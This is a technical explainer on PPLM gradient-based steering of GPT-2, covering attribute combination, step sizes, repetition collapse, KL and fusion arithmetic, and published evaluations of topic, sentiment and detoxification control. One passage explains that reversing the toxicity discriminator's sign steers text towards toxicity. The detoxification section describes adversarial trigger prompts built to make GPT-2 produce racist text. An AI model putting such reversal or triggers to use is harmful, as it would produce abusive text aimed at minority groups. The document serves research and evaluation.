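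PPLM's samples also suggest that steering toward positive sentiment brought in some of the style of reviews. With positive steering, the prompt "The chicken" led to a restaurant review that praised the sauce and the broth, and "The country" led to an advertisement for the country's largest indoor painting event. A discriminator isn't trained to separate approval from the phrases reviewers use to express it, so PPLM can raise the score by imitating a review. GPT-2's existing tendencies may also have contributed, because much of the enthusiastic writing on the web is reviews and advertising.

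### Combining several attribute models

To steer towards several attributes, PPLM adds their log scores and takes the gradient of the total. For two word lists with total probabilities S₁ and S₂, the combined score is

log S₁ + log S₂

Merging the lists would replace the sum of the logs with log(S₁ + S₂). If S₁ is 0.2 and S₂ is 0.0002, doubling S₂ adds 0.69 to the sum of the logs but only about 0.001 to the merged score. Separate lists therefore give much more weight to increases in the neglected topic's probability. If the lists have no words in common, the sum of the logs is highest when each list has half of the next-token probability. The program draws only one token at a time, so the score rewards alternating between topics as much as finding a subject that covers both.

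One of the paper's samples combines word lists for winter, politics and kitchens with the positive sentiment discriminator. It opens with Vladimir Putin signing a law on state oil companies, then abruptly switches to praise for frozen food. Other combinations produce more coherent text, such as a story about a poor man who travels into space, written with the politics and space lists.

Dathathri and colleagues describe the attribute models as control knobs, each with its own strength. But Uber AI's script weights them equally, and when a user combines a word list with a discriminator, it prints a warning that the combination "is not optimized". The paper demonstrates mixed attributes only through samples, with no measure of how often a passage shows all the intended attributes.

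### Reversing the sign

For detoxification, PPLM uses the toxicity discriminator and follows the negative of its gradient, so the text moves away from whatever the discriminator classes as toxic. With two classes, this is almost the same as steering towards the non-toxic class. If p is the probability that the text is toxic, then

∇ log(1 − p) = −[p / (1 − p)] ∇ log p

The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions and differ only in length. PPLM's normalization removes the difference in length, so apart from the KL penalty the updates are identical.

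The same discriminator can therefore make text more toxic, without new data or training, if a user reverses the sign or selects the other class. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use "nearly the same mechanism" this way, but argue that all general-purpose technologies carry such possibilities and that, on balance, their work creates more value than risk. Uber adds that the research advances discussion of what current models can do and how to address their risks. It published no samples from the detoxification tests because it judged that the offence they might cause would outweigh their scientific value.

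This reply rests on a judgment about the overall balance of harms and benefits, but neither the paper nor Uber's article estimates either. Detoxification also protects readers only if the model's operator chooses to use it, while a malicious user needs only a copy of the model and the discriminator. Both uses require access to the cache and gradients, so a company that offers its model only through a text interface prevents outsiders from steering it in either direction.

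## Step size, the KL penalty and the collapse into repetition

The user sets PPLM's strength mainly through the step size α. If α is small, the text stays close to what GPT-2 would have written without steering. If α is too large, the text degenerates into a few repeated words. Dathathri and colleagues published samples from both ends of this range and used six restraints to avoid both extremes.

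### Nine step sizes on one prefix

These samples all use the prefix "The potato" and the science word list, and only the step size α changes. Without steering, GPT-2 wrote about potato chips as a snack. At 0.0001 and 0.001 it wrote encyclopedia-style entries, and the entry at 0.001 mentioned the manufacture of pharmaceuticals. At 0.01, the value in most of the paper's word-list experiments, it wrote that researchers from Johns Hopkins University had warned that potatoes were toxic. At 0.02 it described a study in a scientific journal that traced the potato's taste to one gene, and at 0.04 it wrote about electrons and atomic bonds.

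At 0.05 the passage began with a sentence about eating potato chips in a laboratory experiment, continued "Scientists experiment and experiment experiment", and then repeated "experiment" to the end. At 0.1 GPT-2 wrote "which scientists at the lab" after the prefix, and then only the word "experiment".

The samples at step sizes up to 0.04 are readable but often wrong. One describes electron spin resonance, a measurement technique, as a structure inside the potato. Steering may not be the cause, since the sample at 0.0001 already puts the potato in the carrot family.

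The sweep has only one sample per step size, so it can't locate the boundary precisely. Its sample at 0.03 is readable, but two other science samples at 0.03 collapsed, one into "experiment" and one into "science". Text can also repeat words without collapsing. Dathathri and colleagues raised α to 0.02 or 0.03 to connect unlikely prefixes with a topic, and the sample that paired the prefix "The lake" with the politics list ended in phrases such as "property tax assessed property value tax rate".

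### How one word takes over

The word-list score covers only the next position, so a tenth "experiment" can earn as much as the first.

The earlier worked example, whose list contains only "atom", shows how quickly this can become a problem. The table shows the effect of moving the first cached value different distances along its initial gradient. If each draw produces "atom" with probability p, a run of the word lasts 1/(1 − p) tokens on average.

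| Length of the step | p(atom) | Average run of "atom" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 51 |

Doubling the step from 5 to 10 raises the probability by only 0.16 but makes the average run nine times as long. A similar effect could explain why a sample at 0.04 reads normally and one at 0.05 does not.

In a real model, p also rises during the run. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) calls this self-reinforcement. When a language model repeats a sentence, the probability of each repeated token increases almost steadily with the number of repetitions. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) traces this to ordinary training text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. Learning this pattern improves a model's predictions of normal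 prose, but it also makes a fourth "experiment" more likely after three.

Random sampling usually helps a model escape repetition. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found strong self-reinforcement under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and much less under random sampling. PPLM samples from the ten most probable tokens, but if steering gives one of them a probability of 0.98, sampling differs little from greedy decoding.

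PPLM's carried-over cache probably strengthens the loop, because each repeated "experiment" adds its keys and values to a cache that earlier updates have already pushed towards the list. Yang and colleagues' later plug-in method avoids this build-up by resetting the cache between tokens.

The first misplaced word needs a separate explanation. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, argue that PPLM pushes for the attribute even at positions where none of the language model's likely words fit it. They steered "The potato" with the military list at three strengths. At 0.03 the text remained about vegetables, and at 0.06 it described an army attack on the potato plant. At 0.09 it called the potato "one of the world's first war weapons" and soon reached "war war for war". Just after "first", unsteered GPT-2 had favoured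 words such as "vegetables" and "crops", whereas PPLM's top candidate was "war". This account is compatible with self-reinforcement, since a strong push introduces the misplaced word and the model's tendency to repeat then keeps it in the text.

### The published settings

Dathathri and colleagues used these settings in their main experiments:

| Task | Updates per token (m) | Step size (α) | Gradient exponent (γ) | KL weight | Fusion weight |
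|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six topic word lists | 3 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Religion word list | 3 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Sentiment | 10 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Detoxification | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The step sizes are not directly comparable across tasks, because an update moves a layer's cache by exactly α only when γ = 1. If γ = 1.5 and the largest gradient so far has length 0.01, an update using that gradient has length α/√0.01, or 10α. An α of 0.01 for a word list can therefore move the cache farther than an α of 0.03 for sentiment.

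### Why the KL penalty has little effect at first

The KL penalty compares the steered next-token distribution p̃ with the unsteered distribution p:

KL(p̃ ‖ p) = Σᵢ p̃ᵢ log(p̃ᵢ / pᵢ)

PPLM multiplies this by 0.01 and subtracts it from the attribute score before taking the gradient. The penalty therefore acts on the perturbation ΔH and affects the next token only through the cache.

Its gradient is

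∇KL = Σᵢ [log(p̃ᵢ / pᵢ) + 1] ∇p̃ᵢ

When the cache is unshifted, p̃ equals p and every logarithm is zero, which leaves Σᵢ ∇p̃ᵢ. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The penalty therefore cannot affect the first of the m updates to an unshifted cache. With a word list and m = 3, it can affect only the second and third.

For a small perturbation, the penalty grows with the square of the distance:

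KL ≈ ½ ΔHᵀ F ΔH

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly the next-token distribution responds to each change in the cache. The attribute score rises roughly in proportion to the distance moved, so the gain always outweighs the penalty if the step is small enough.

The worked example makes the difference concrete. After its first step, of length 1, the terms for "atom", "chip" and "the" give a divergence of

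0.331 · log(0.331/0.212) + 0.448 · log(0.448/0.576) + 0.221 · log(0.221/0.212) ≈ 0.044

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. At a weight of 0.01 the penalty is 0.00044, while the log-probability of "atom" rose by about 0.45, a thousand times as much. With a step a tenth as long, the gain falls to 0.048 but the divergence falls to 0.0004, less than a hundredth of its earlier value.

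At the second step, the penalty's gradient is nonzero but small. At the attention output, the weighted penalty's gradient has length 0.0019, about 0.2% of the length of the score's gradient (0.805).

For a word list, the KL penalty at the published weight of 0.01 stays small relative to the gain in score, even with larger steps. Let S be the list's total probability before steering, and suppose an update raises all the listed words by one factor and lowers all the others by another. Moving all the probability to the list then gives a gain in score and a KL divergence that both equal −log S. The penalty therefore offsets only 1% of the gain for a complete collapse, and less for any smaller move of this kind. In the worked example, an optimiser run to the best trade-off at this weight would give "atom" a probability of almost exactly 1. With a KL weight of 1, it would stop at 0.59. At the published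 weight, the small number of updates and their limited length do much more than the penalty to prevent a collapse.

Because PPLM normalises the combined gradient, with γ = 1 the penalty can turn an update but cannot shorten it.

The penalty probably matters more in two situations. The first is after PPLM has steered a few tokens, because each new token then starts from a shifted cache and the penalty has a gradient from the first update. When the worked example was extended earlier to a third cached token, the divergence was already 0.019 before PPLM took a new step. The second is with a discriminator in a long passage, where the score's gradient is weaker. If that gradient were a hundred times smaller, the 0.2% in the worked example would become about 23%.

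The vanishing gradient and the square law hold for any language model with a smooth output distribution, and the 1% limit holds for any word list under the stated assumption. The example's other numbers do not transfer to GPT-2, which has a far larger vocabulary and cache. With only three words and one attention head, the example can't show at what α real text becomes unreadable or how the penalty affects grammar.

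Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) give the penalty more credit in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*. In their chatbot tests, PPLM had lower perplexity than weighted decoding, and they suggest that the KL penalty and fusion together kept its output close to the original model's distribution. Based on the arithmetic above, fusion may have contributed more of that benefit than the penalty, at least early in a response.

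### Mixing the unsteered distribution back in

Fusion acts after the cache updates, on the probabilities from which the program draws. It takes a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions:

p_fused = (1/β) · p̃^g · p^(1−g)

Here g is the fusion weight, which the paper writes as γ_gm, and β rescales the result so it sums to 1. At g = 1 the program uses only the steered distribution, and at g = 0 it uses only the unsteered one. Dathathri and colleagues found values of g from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well.

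For "atom" in the worked example, with g = 0.9,

0.331^0.9 · 0.212^0.1 ≈ 0.317

The same calculation gives about 0.459 for "chip" and 0.220 for "the". The three numbers add up to 0.996, and dividing by this sum gives p(atom) = 0.318. Fusion has removed about a ninth of the increase. At g = 0.8 the probability would be 0.305.

Fusion has a much larger effect on a word that is very unlikely under unsteered GPT-2. Suppose steering raises a word's probability from one in a million to 0.5, and the other words keep their relative proportions. Fusion at 0.9 then lowers it to 0.20, and fusion at 0.8 lowers it to 0.06. Fusion at 0.9 removes a tenth of the change in log-odds, so it removes more when the change is large.

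Fusion can therefore help keep out the first misplaced word. Once a loop has begun, fusion and the KL penalty are both much weaker, because they tie the next word to the predictions of the unsteered GPT-2, which also favor repetition after repetitive text. Suppose that after several copies of "experiment", the unsteered model gives the word a probability of 0.9 and the steered model gives it 0.97. Fusion at 0.9 lowers the 0.97 only to 0.966. The KL divergence is about 0.037, less than after the single harmless step in the worked example.

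### Limiting the updates themselves

Early stopping limits how many tokens PPLM steers. Dathathri and colleagues reran the two collapsed samples at α = 0.03 with otherwise the same settings, but stopped updating the cache after 20 tokens. One original passage had reached "A potato chip experiment, or experiment experiment" and never recovered. The new version opens the same way but continues after "or" with "chip experiment", then describes a dubious study of how food turns into a drug. The text is grammatical again and still vaguely scientific.

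The topic can persist after steering stops because GPT-2 is still influenced by the words already in the passage and by the earlier cache shifts, which PPLM does not undo. But steering must stop before the repetition starts, because if the passage already contains a long run of one word, GPT-2 may continue it without further steering.

The update window limits which cached keys and values can change. Dathathri and colleagues set it to five positions for word lists and found that this produced more fluent passages. With three updates per token, each cached key-value pair would be updated at most 15 times before it left the window. Sentiment steering has no window, so over a 50-token passage with ten updates per token, the prefix's keys and values can be updated about 500 times.

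The mask described earlier appears to select the oldest positions. If the published samples came from code with that mask, the limit of 15 updates did not apply, and fluency improved because the code left the recent tokens alone.

Adaptive normalisation, the division by the largest gradient length so far, M, limits how far each word-list update goes. With a current gradient of length ‖g‖, an update has length

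α ‖g‖ / M^1.5

The aim was smaller updates where a listed word is unlikely, but the formula for the score suggests that nearly the opposite may happen. If the proportions within the list and among the other words stay fixed, the slopes of log S with respect to the logits are all proportional to 1 − S, where S is the list's current total probability. They are near their maximum when S is 0.001 and about a tenth of that when S is 0.9. In the worked example, the gradient at the attention output shrinks from 0.976 to 0.805 as p(atom) rises from 0.21 to 0.33.

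The gradient that reaches the cache also depends on how strongly the cache affects the logits at that position, so the intended effect may still occur at times. More predictably, updates shrink when a listed word is already likely. This helps limit repetition, because PPLM stops pushing hard for a word that GPT-2 is about to write. It helps little at the positions that concern Gu and colleagues, where no listed word fits.

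### Throwing away repetitive samples

The last restraint filters passages after they are generated. For most tasks, Dathathri and colleagues generated ten samples at a time and measured how repetitive each one was. Dist-1 is the number of different words divided by the length of the passage, and Dist-2 and Dist-3 are the same measure for two-word and three-word sequences. They discarded any sample whose average of the three scores fell below a threshold, 0.85 for word lists and 0.9 for sentiment. For detoxification, they generated one sample at a time and turned the filter off by setting the threshold to zero.

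A 50-word passage made up of ten different words followed by 40 copies of "experiment" contains only 11 distinct words, 11 distinct pairs and 11 distinct triples. Its average is about 0.22, so the filter removes it. A passage of the same length with a run of eight copies and no other repetition would still pass a threshold of 0.85. The filter therefore catches a full collapse more reliably than a short run of repeated words.

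Filtering has to come before reranking, which keeps the samples with the highest attribute scores. In a passage that repeats "experiment", the science list has a very high probability at almost every position, so reranking without the filter would tend to choose the samples that had collapsed into repetition.

### Looking for a workable range

Madotto and colleagues mapped the trade-off for DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. They varied the step size and the number of updates per token. For each combination, they added the log perplexity of the response under GPT-2 to the loss of a separate sentiment classifier. A low total means the response is fluent and has the intended sentiment.

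Weak steering left responses positive, even when the target was negative sentiment. When the step size and number of updates were both too high, the responses lost their fluency. The range of settings that worked between these extremes was smaller for negative sentiment than for positive. Madotto and colleagues suggest that DialoGPT tends to respond positively because its developers filtered offensive responses out of the training data. Negative steering has to overcome that tendency, which leaves less room before the text breaks down. The best step size therefore depends on the language model as well as the attribute. A total score for fluency and sentiment doesn't show which of the two failed, since a fluent response with the wrong sentiment can score the same as an incoherent one with the right sentiment. Madotto and colleagues later trained small add-on networks, called adapters, to imitate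 PPLM's responses without updates at every token.

Perplexity alone is a poor guide to the right setting. *PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) ran a broader search, testing 400 random combinations of step size, KL weight, fusion weight and early-stopping point. It generated five 20-token texts per combination for each of 31 pairs of prompt and word list. Higher values of all four settings were associated with lower perplexity, but higher step sizes and fusion weights were also associated with more repetition.

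Surprisingly, text looks more fluent under stronger steering. One likely explanation is that repetition lowers perplexity, because after a few copies of "experiment", another copy is easy to predict. Some of the word lists also consisted of the most common English words, which are easy to predict in any case. A user who tuned PPLM for low perplexity alone could choose settings that cause loops.

The word list also affects what goes wrong. In an ICLR Blog Track experiment, GPT-2 was steered towards common English words. At α = 0.08, it produced a readable if clumsy answer about steam engines. At 0.2, it began its sentences with lowercase letters, because the list contained "the" and "and" but not "The" and "And".

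Instead of searching for one good strength, Gu and colleagues changed the strength at every token. For a word list, they multiply the steering strength by

f = (total probability of the listed words under the unsteered model) / τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. If GPT-2 gives the listed words half the threshold probability, the steering is half as strong. If it gives them twice the threshold, the steering doubles. This is close to what Dathathri and colleagues wanted from adaptive normalisation, but Gu and colleagues compute it directly from the unsteered probabilities.

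With this rule, the passage described the potato as one of the world's first major crops and then as a food of the British navy, introducing the military topic where GPT-2 already favoured words like "army" and "navy". On the military list, the rule raised the average number of listed words per passage from 1.37 to 2.03, while perplexity fell from 68.1 to 64.7. The increase in perplexity for each additional listed word fell from about 9.4 points to 5.6 for the military list, and from 7.6 to 0.3 for politics. The military list improved less because many of its words have civilian meanings, so a high probability for "company" or "tank" does not necessarily mean that GPT-2 is likely to write about war.

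For users who keep a fixed strength, Dathathri and colleagues' code repository suggests reducing repetition by lowering the step size, raising the KL weight or lowering the fusion weight, or stopping the updates early, for example after 30 tokens. A small increase in the KL weight is unlikely to help much when steering with a word list, because the published weight penalizes a collapse so little.

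The paper's settings are also a poor starting point for the repository's main script, because the best settings for the two differ roughly fivefold, as mentioned earlier. Dathathri and colleagues' example command for "The potato" with the military list uses α = 0.03 and a fusion weight of 0.99, compared with 0.01 and 0.9 in the paper. They advise researchers who use PPLM as a baseline either to run the paper's own models with the paper's settings or to tune the settings again. A comparison that runs the main script with the paper's settings could make PPLM look weaker or more repetitive than it is.

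## What the evaluations of PPLM found

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM with human readers and automatic measures. It often steered GPT-2 towards the chosen topic or sentiment, but readers noticed damage to the sentiment-steered text that perplexity scores did not reflect. Later researchers used PPLM as a baseline for reducing toxic language. In some of their tests it produced the lowest toxicity of any method tested, and in others it had almost no effect.

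### Four variants, judged in pairs

Dathathri and colleagues compared plain GPT-2, GPT-2 with reranking, GPT-2 with cache updates, and GPT-2 with both, to separate the effect of the cache updates from that of reranking. The reranked variants started from ten drafts and also discarded repetitive ones.

The topic evaluation used 20 neutral openings, such as "In summary" and "The connection". Each variant generated three passages for each pairing of an opening with one of the seven word lists, for a total of 420. The sentiment evaluation used 15 openings, such as "The chicken" and "The last time", and each variant generated 45 positive and 45 negative passages.

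Nine outside annotators read the passages in pairs without knowing which variant had produced them. They chose the passage that better matched the attribute, or answered "both" or "neither". Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority answer counted. The annotators also rated each passage's fluency from 1 to 5.

| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topics) | Perplexity (topics) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) | Perplexity (sentiment) |
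|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 39.9 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 38.4 | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 43.6 | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Updates and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 44.0 | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

The paper's text swaps the first two topic figures from its table, giving 15.8% for plain GPT-2 and 11.1% for reranking. The results for each of the seven topics match the table.

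The percentages also depend on what the annotators compared. On the same seven topics, the full method scored 51.7% against the other variants but 47.8% against weighted decoding. Annotators who prefer one passage probably give the other no credit, even if it touches on the topic.

### Topics depend on the updates

Cache updates raised topic relevance by about 36 percentage points, with or without reranking. Reranking added just under 5 points in either case.

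Reranking can only choose among existing drafts. Plain GPT-2 was on topic about one time in nine, so ten drafts contain an average of 1.1 on-topic passages. In the topic test, Dathathri and colleagues kept the best three of the ten, so even with a perfect ranking only about 37% of the kept passages would have been on topic. In the sentiment test they kept only the best one, a rule that would have raised the limit for topics to about 69%. This difference in test design may explain part of the contrast between topics and sentiment. But reranking fell well short of even the 37% limit, so the word-list score was also a poor measure of whether a finished passage was on topic.

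The full method's results varied widely by topic, from 27.2% for military to 69.4% for politics, with legal at 40.6% and computers at 64.4%. For updates alone, the detailed results give 4.7% for space and 5.8% for computers. With those two values, the seven topics average 33.8%, so the values cannot both be right if the reported average of 46.9% is correct.

Each figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. Values of 47% and 58% would bring the average to about 47%. The reranked results also support this, because the reported figure for space with reranking is 45.0%. At a rate of 4.7%, ten drafts would contain about half an on-topic passage on average, so keeping three of them could give at most 16%. The paper's remark that computers and space were harder to control than religion, science and politics may come from the same two misprints, since computers came second of the seven topics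 under the full method.

### Sentiment depends on the direction

For sentiment, reranking alone worked about as well on average as updates alone. Together they raised accuracy by 54 points, more than the 42-point sum of their separate gains. Dathathri and colleagues say reranking works well because GPT-2 often writes, for example, a negative passage without any steering. The separate results for each target show how much this matters. They include results for the clickbait discriminator, which the annotators judged in the same way.

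| Target | Plain GPT-2 | Reranking only | Updates only | Updates and reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3.7% | 28.1% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| Negative | 34.8% | 54.8% | 37.8% | 72.6% |
| Clickbait | 36.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% | 60.7% |

For positive text, the updates had a larger effect than reranking. When 3.7% of drafts are positive, ten drafts have only about a 31% chance of including a positive one, so reranking could not have helped much more. For negative text and clickbait, the updates alone changed accuracy by about 3 points, up in one case and down in the other. With 45 passages per variant, a change that small could easily be due to chance.

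The updates still helped with these two targets when combined with reranking, and the full method beat reranking alone by 18 points for negative text and 12 for clickbait. One possible explanation is that the updates make some drafts strongly negative and ruin others. Annotators would score the ruined drafts low, but reranking and the repetition filter would remove many of them. The paper doesn't test this, but the fluency ratings are consistent with it.

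A separate classifier trained on IMDB film reviews also ranked the full method highest. Plain GPT-2 scored 52.2%, reranking alone 62.2%, updates alone 64.4% and the two together 78.8%. The gaps are smaller than in the human results, probably because annotators could answer "neither", while the classifier had to label every passage positive or negative. A neutral passage therefore had about an even chance of counting as a success with the classifier.

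### When perplexity misses the damage

In the sentiment test, updates lowered the average fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. That is a large drop, and too large to attribute to chance with 90 passages per variant. Perplexity barely changed, going from 42.1 to 41.8, so it did not reflect the loss of fluency.

Reranking and filtering brought the rating back up to 3.29. The filter probably accounts for much of the gain, since the discriminator's score doesn't directly measure fluency. The full method's text was still less fluent than plain GPT-2's, even with ten drafts per passage. In the topic test, fluency fell much less, from 3.60 to 3.39 with updates alone and to 3.52 with reranking.

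Repetition could explain the mismatch, since repetition lowers perplexity. The clearest sign of this is in the results for the religion list, where updates alone lowered the fluency rating from 3.66 to 3.20, improved perplexity from 44.0 to 36.4, and reduced the share of distinct words from 0.39 to 0.35. The evidence for sentiment conflicts. With updates, the share of distinct words fell from 0.37 to 0.33 in the combined results but rose to 0.45 in the separate results for positive and negative text.

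Perplexity does rise with other kinds of damage. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used PPLM to steer the sentiment of GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). Perplexity rose from 29.3 to 142.1 when steering towards positive text and to 181.8 towards negative. They traced the increase to occasional passages with extremely high perplexity, which suggested degeneration. The share of distinct words rose slightly, so the problem in these passages was probably unlikely word choices rather than repetition.

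PPLM's control was also weak in this test. Liu and colleagues chose neutral prompts that plain GPT-2 continued positively half the time. PPLM raised that share to only 52.7% when steering towards positive text and lowered it to 39.1% when steering towards negative text. On prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, PPLM produced positive text 8.7% of the time when steering towards it.

However, Liu and colleagues had tuned PPLM for toxicity and lacked the resources to repeat the tuning for sentiment. They also scored all 25 continuations of each prompt, without the reranking that nearly doubled PPLM's accuracy in the original test. Their result is therefore closer to a test of the updates alone, at settings chosen for another task.

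### Against CTRL, weighted decoding and fine-tuning

Dathathri and colleagues also compared the full method with three other ways of controlling text. In each comparison, PPLM had the advantage of choosing from ten drafts.

CTRL, the model trained with control codes, had suitable codes for five of the seven topics. Its nearly deterministic sampling produced one passage per opening, for a total of 100. Annotators judged 50.0% of them on topic, compared with 56.0% for PPLM, and rated the two about equally fluent. Religion raised CTRL's average considerably, because its "Christianity" code scored 100% there, while it averaged 37.5% on the other four topics. With 20 passages per topic, a single passage changes a topic's score by 5 points.

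CTRL scored 76.7% on sentiment and PPLM scored 70.0%, but CTRL was tested on only 30 passages, so the gap amounts to two passages. The results don't show a reliable difference between the methods on either task, even though CTRL needed compute-heavy training that PPLM avoids.

Weighted decoding scored 35.7% on topics, compared with 47.8% for PPLM. Weighted decoding had no reranking, so the fairer comparison is with PPLM's updates alone, which scored 46.9% in the four-way test. On the legal list, however, weighted decoding scored 63.3%, above the full PPLM method's 40.6% in the four-way test.

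For sentiment, weighted decoding scored 18.9%, about the same as plain GPT-2. This is likely because the discriminator averages over the whole passage, so adding one candidate token barely changes its score. Weighted decoding then multiplies every token's probability by nearly the same number, which leaves the distribution almost unchanged. PPLM avoids this problem by normalising the gradient. Dathathri and colleagues did not give weighted decoding a comparable way to amplify small differences, such as raising the discriminator's score to a power. Doing so might have improved its results.

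The comparison with Ziegler and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 covered only positive sentiment, with 45 passages from each method. PPLM scored 84.4%. The paper gives the fine-tuned model 13.3% in its main results and 26.7% in its detailed results, and doesn't explain the difference. However, the IMDB classifier judged 77.8% of the fine-tuned model's passages positive, almost the same as PPLM's share, and the model's perplexity was 217. Ziegler and colleagues had trained it to continue whole passages, so it may have handled openings of two or three words poorly.

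### The detoxification test

Dathathri and colleagues used two kinds of prompt to test whether PPLM could reduce toxic language. The natural prompts were the single words "Asians", "Jews" and "Blacks". The adversarial prompts were strings of mostly unrelated words that a program had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. The paper's text mentions nine of these strings, but its results list ten.

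GPT-2 generated 50 passages from each prompt with PPLM and 50 without, and four volunteers labelled passages as toxic or non-toxic. This test used PPLM without reranking or the repetition filter.

| Prompt | Toxic without PPLM | Toxic with PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Ten adversarial prompts | 318 of 500 (63.6%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) |
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
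| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

Toxicity fell sharply for every adversarial prompt, and the highest remaining rate was 12%. None of the changes for the three natural prompts was statistically significant. Toxic passages rose by one for the prompt "Blacks" and fell overall from 15 to 10 out of 150, a drop too small to show whether PPLM helps with natural prompts.

The large effect on adversarial prompts may not come entirely from the toxicity discriminator. The optimisation program selected the words in these prompts to exploit GPT-2's exact calculations, so any disturbance of the cache might weaken them. Random changes of the same size would have tested this, but the paper reports no such control. It also doesn't test prompts optimised against GPT-2 with PPLM already running, which an attacker who knew about the defence would use. Finally, it gives no fluency ratings for the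 detoxified passages, even though volunteers could have labelled a passage non-toxic simply because it had become meaningless.

### PPLM in other researchers' toxicity tests

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial service that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic. They reported the highest score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts, and the probability that at least one of them scores 0.5 or more.

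PPLM had the lowest toxicity of all the methods tested. On toxic prompts, it cut the average maximum toxicity from 0.75 to 0.52 and the probability of a toxic continuation from 0.88 to 0.49. On non-toxic prompts, that probability fell from 0.48 to 0.17.

Liu and colleagues used non-toxic prompts from the same collection a year later and found almost no benefit. The probability fell from 0.520 to 0.518, or about two prompts in a thousand, while perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.6. The two tests differed in several ways:

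| | Gehman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large |
| Model steered with PPLM | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
| Continuations per prompt | 25 unsteered, 10 with PPLM | 25 for both |
| Token sampling | Nucleus for unsteered, top 10 for PPLM | Nucleus for both |
| PPLM step size | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Average maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | 0.51 → 0.32 | 0.527 → 0.520 |
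| Probability of a toxic continuation, non-toxic prompts | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.520 → 0.518 |

The number of continuations matters because a model is less likely to produce a toxic one in ten attempts than in 25. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, plain GPT-2's probability would fall from 0.48 with 25 continuations to about 0.23 with ten. Prompts differ in risk, so the true figure would be higher, but PPLM's 0.17 is a much smaller improvement on 0.23 than on 0.48.

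The sampling rule may also have favoured PPLM. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. That set can contain hundreds of tokens when many continuations are plausible, whereas top-10 sampling always excludes every token ranked below tenth. If offensive words tend to rank lower, top-10 sampling removes many of them without any steering.

Model size is less likely to explain the difference, because Gehman and colleagues found similar toxicity in GPT-2 Small and Medium, and the unsteered scores in the two tests were close. Poor tuning could account for part of it, since Liu and colleagues retrained the discriminator for the larger model and chose their settings on only twenty prompts. Their comparison is the fairer of the two, and it gives little support to the large reduction in toxicity found in the earlier test.

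Other tests also found weaker results than the first. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) found that PPLM caused repetition and lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity score by only 3.15 points on these prompts, even though it had access to the discriminator used for the final scoring.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) applied PPLM to a different model, trained on C4, a collection of web text. With PPLM, the probability of a toxic continuation was 0.25 on non-toxic prompts and 0.76 on toxic ones. Both figures are higher than those Gehman and colleagues reported for GPT-2, but they aren't directly comparable because the models differ.

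All these results date from 2020 to 2022 and concern GPT-2 or models of its generation. They also rely on automatic toxicity scoring, which makes errors. When Gehman and colleagues labelled 100 GPT-2 passages by hand, their labels matched Perspective API's on 80% of them. Liu and colleagues warn that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups. A method could therefore improve its score by avoiding those mentions. PPLM may do this, since its discriminator was trained on online comments and could have learned the same bias.

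The scores have also changed over time because the company behind Perspective API retrains it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the original prompts in February 2023 and found that the number counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the continuations that Liu and colleagues had generated with PPLM and other methods, and those from a newer method called UDDIA.

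All the scores fell, but most methods kept nearly the same position relative to one another. The exceptions were UDDIA, which now looked relatively more toxic, and a version of GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text, which looked relatively less toxic. PPLM was not an exception, so its near tie with plain GPT-2 probably still holds under the newer scoring. But its published scores are no longer a fair benchmark for newer methods, which could look better simply because the classifier has become more lenient. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to rescore any older text that has been released and to treat scores for unreleased text as outdated.

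## What the backward passes cost, and training a network to replace them

PPLM recalculates its gradients for every token it generates, which makes it far slower than ordinary generation. Published timings range from about one second per token to two and a half minutes. Two research groups later sped up generation by using gradient steering only to produce training examples, then training a small network to reproduce the results without gradients.

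### Counting the passes

With a key-value cache, plain GPT-2 needs one forward pass per token, which processes only the newest token. The number of passes PPLM needs can be calculated from Uber AI's *run_pplm.py* and the paper's usual numbers of updates.

| Work for each token | Word list, 3 updates | Discriminator, 10 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass on the plain text, for the unsteered distribution | 1 | 1 |
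| Forward passes with the shifted cache | 3 | 10 |
| Forward passes with the soft token | 0 | 10 |
| Backward passes through each of these | 3 | 20 |
| Final forward pass before the draw | 1 | 1 |
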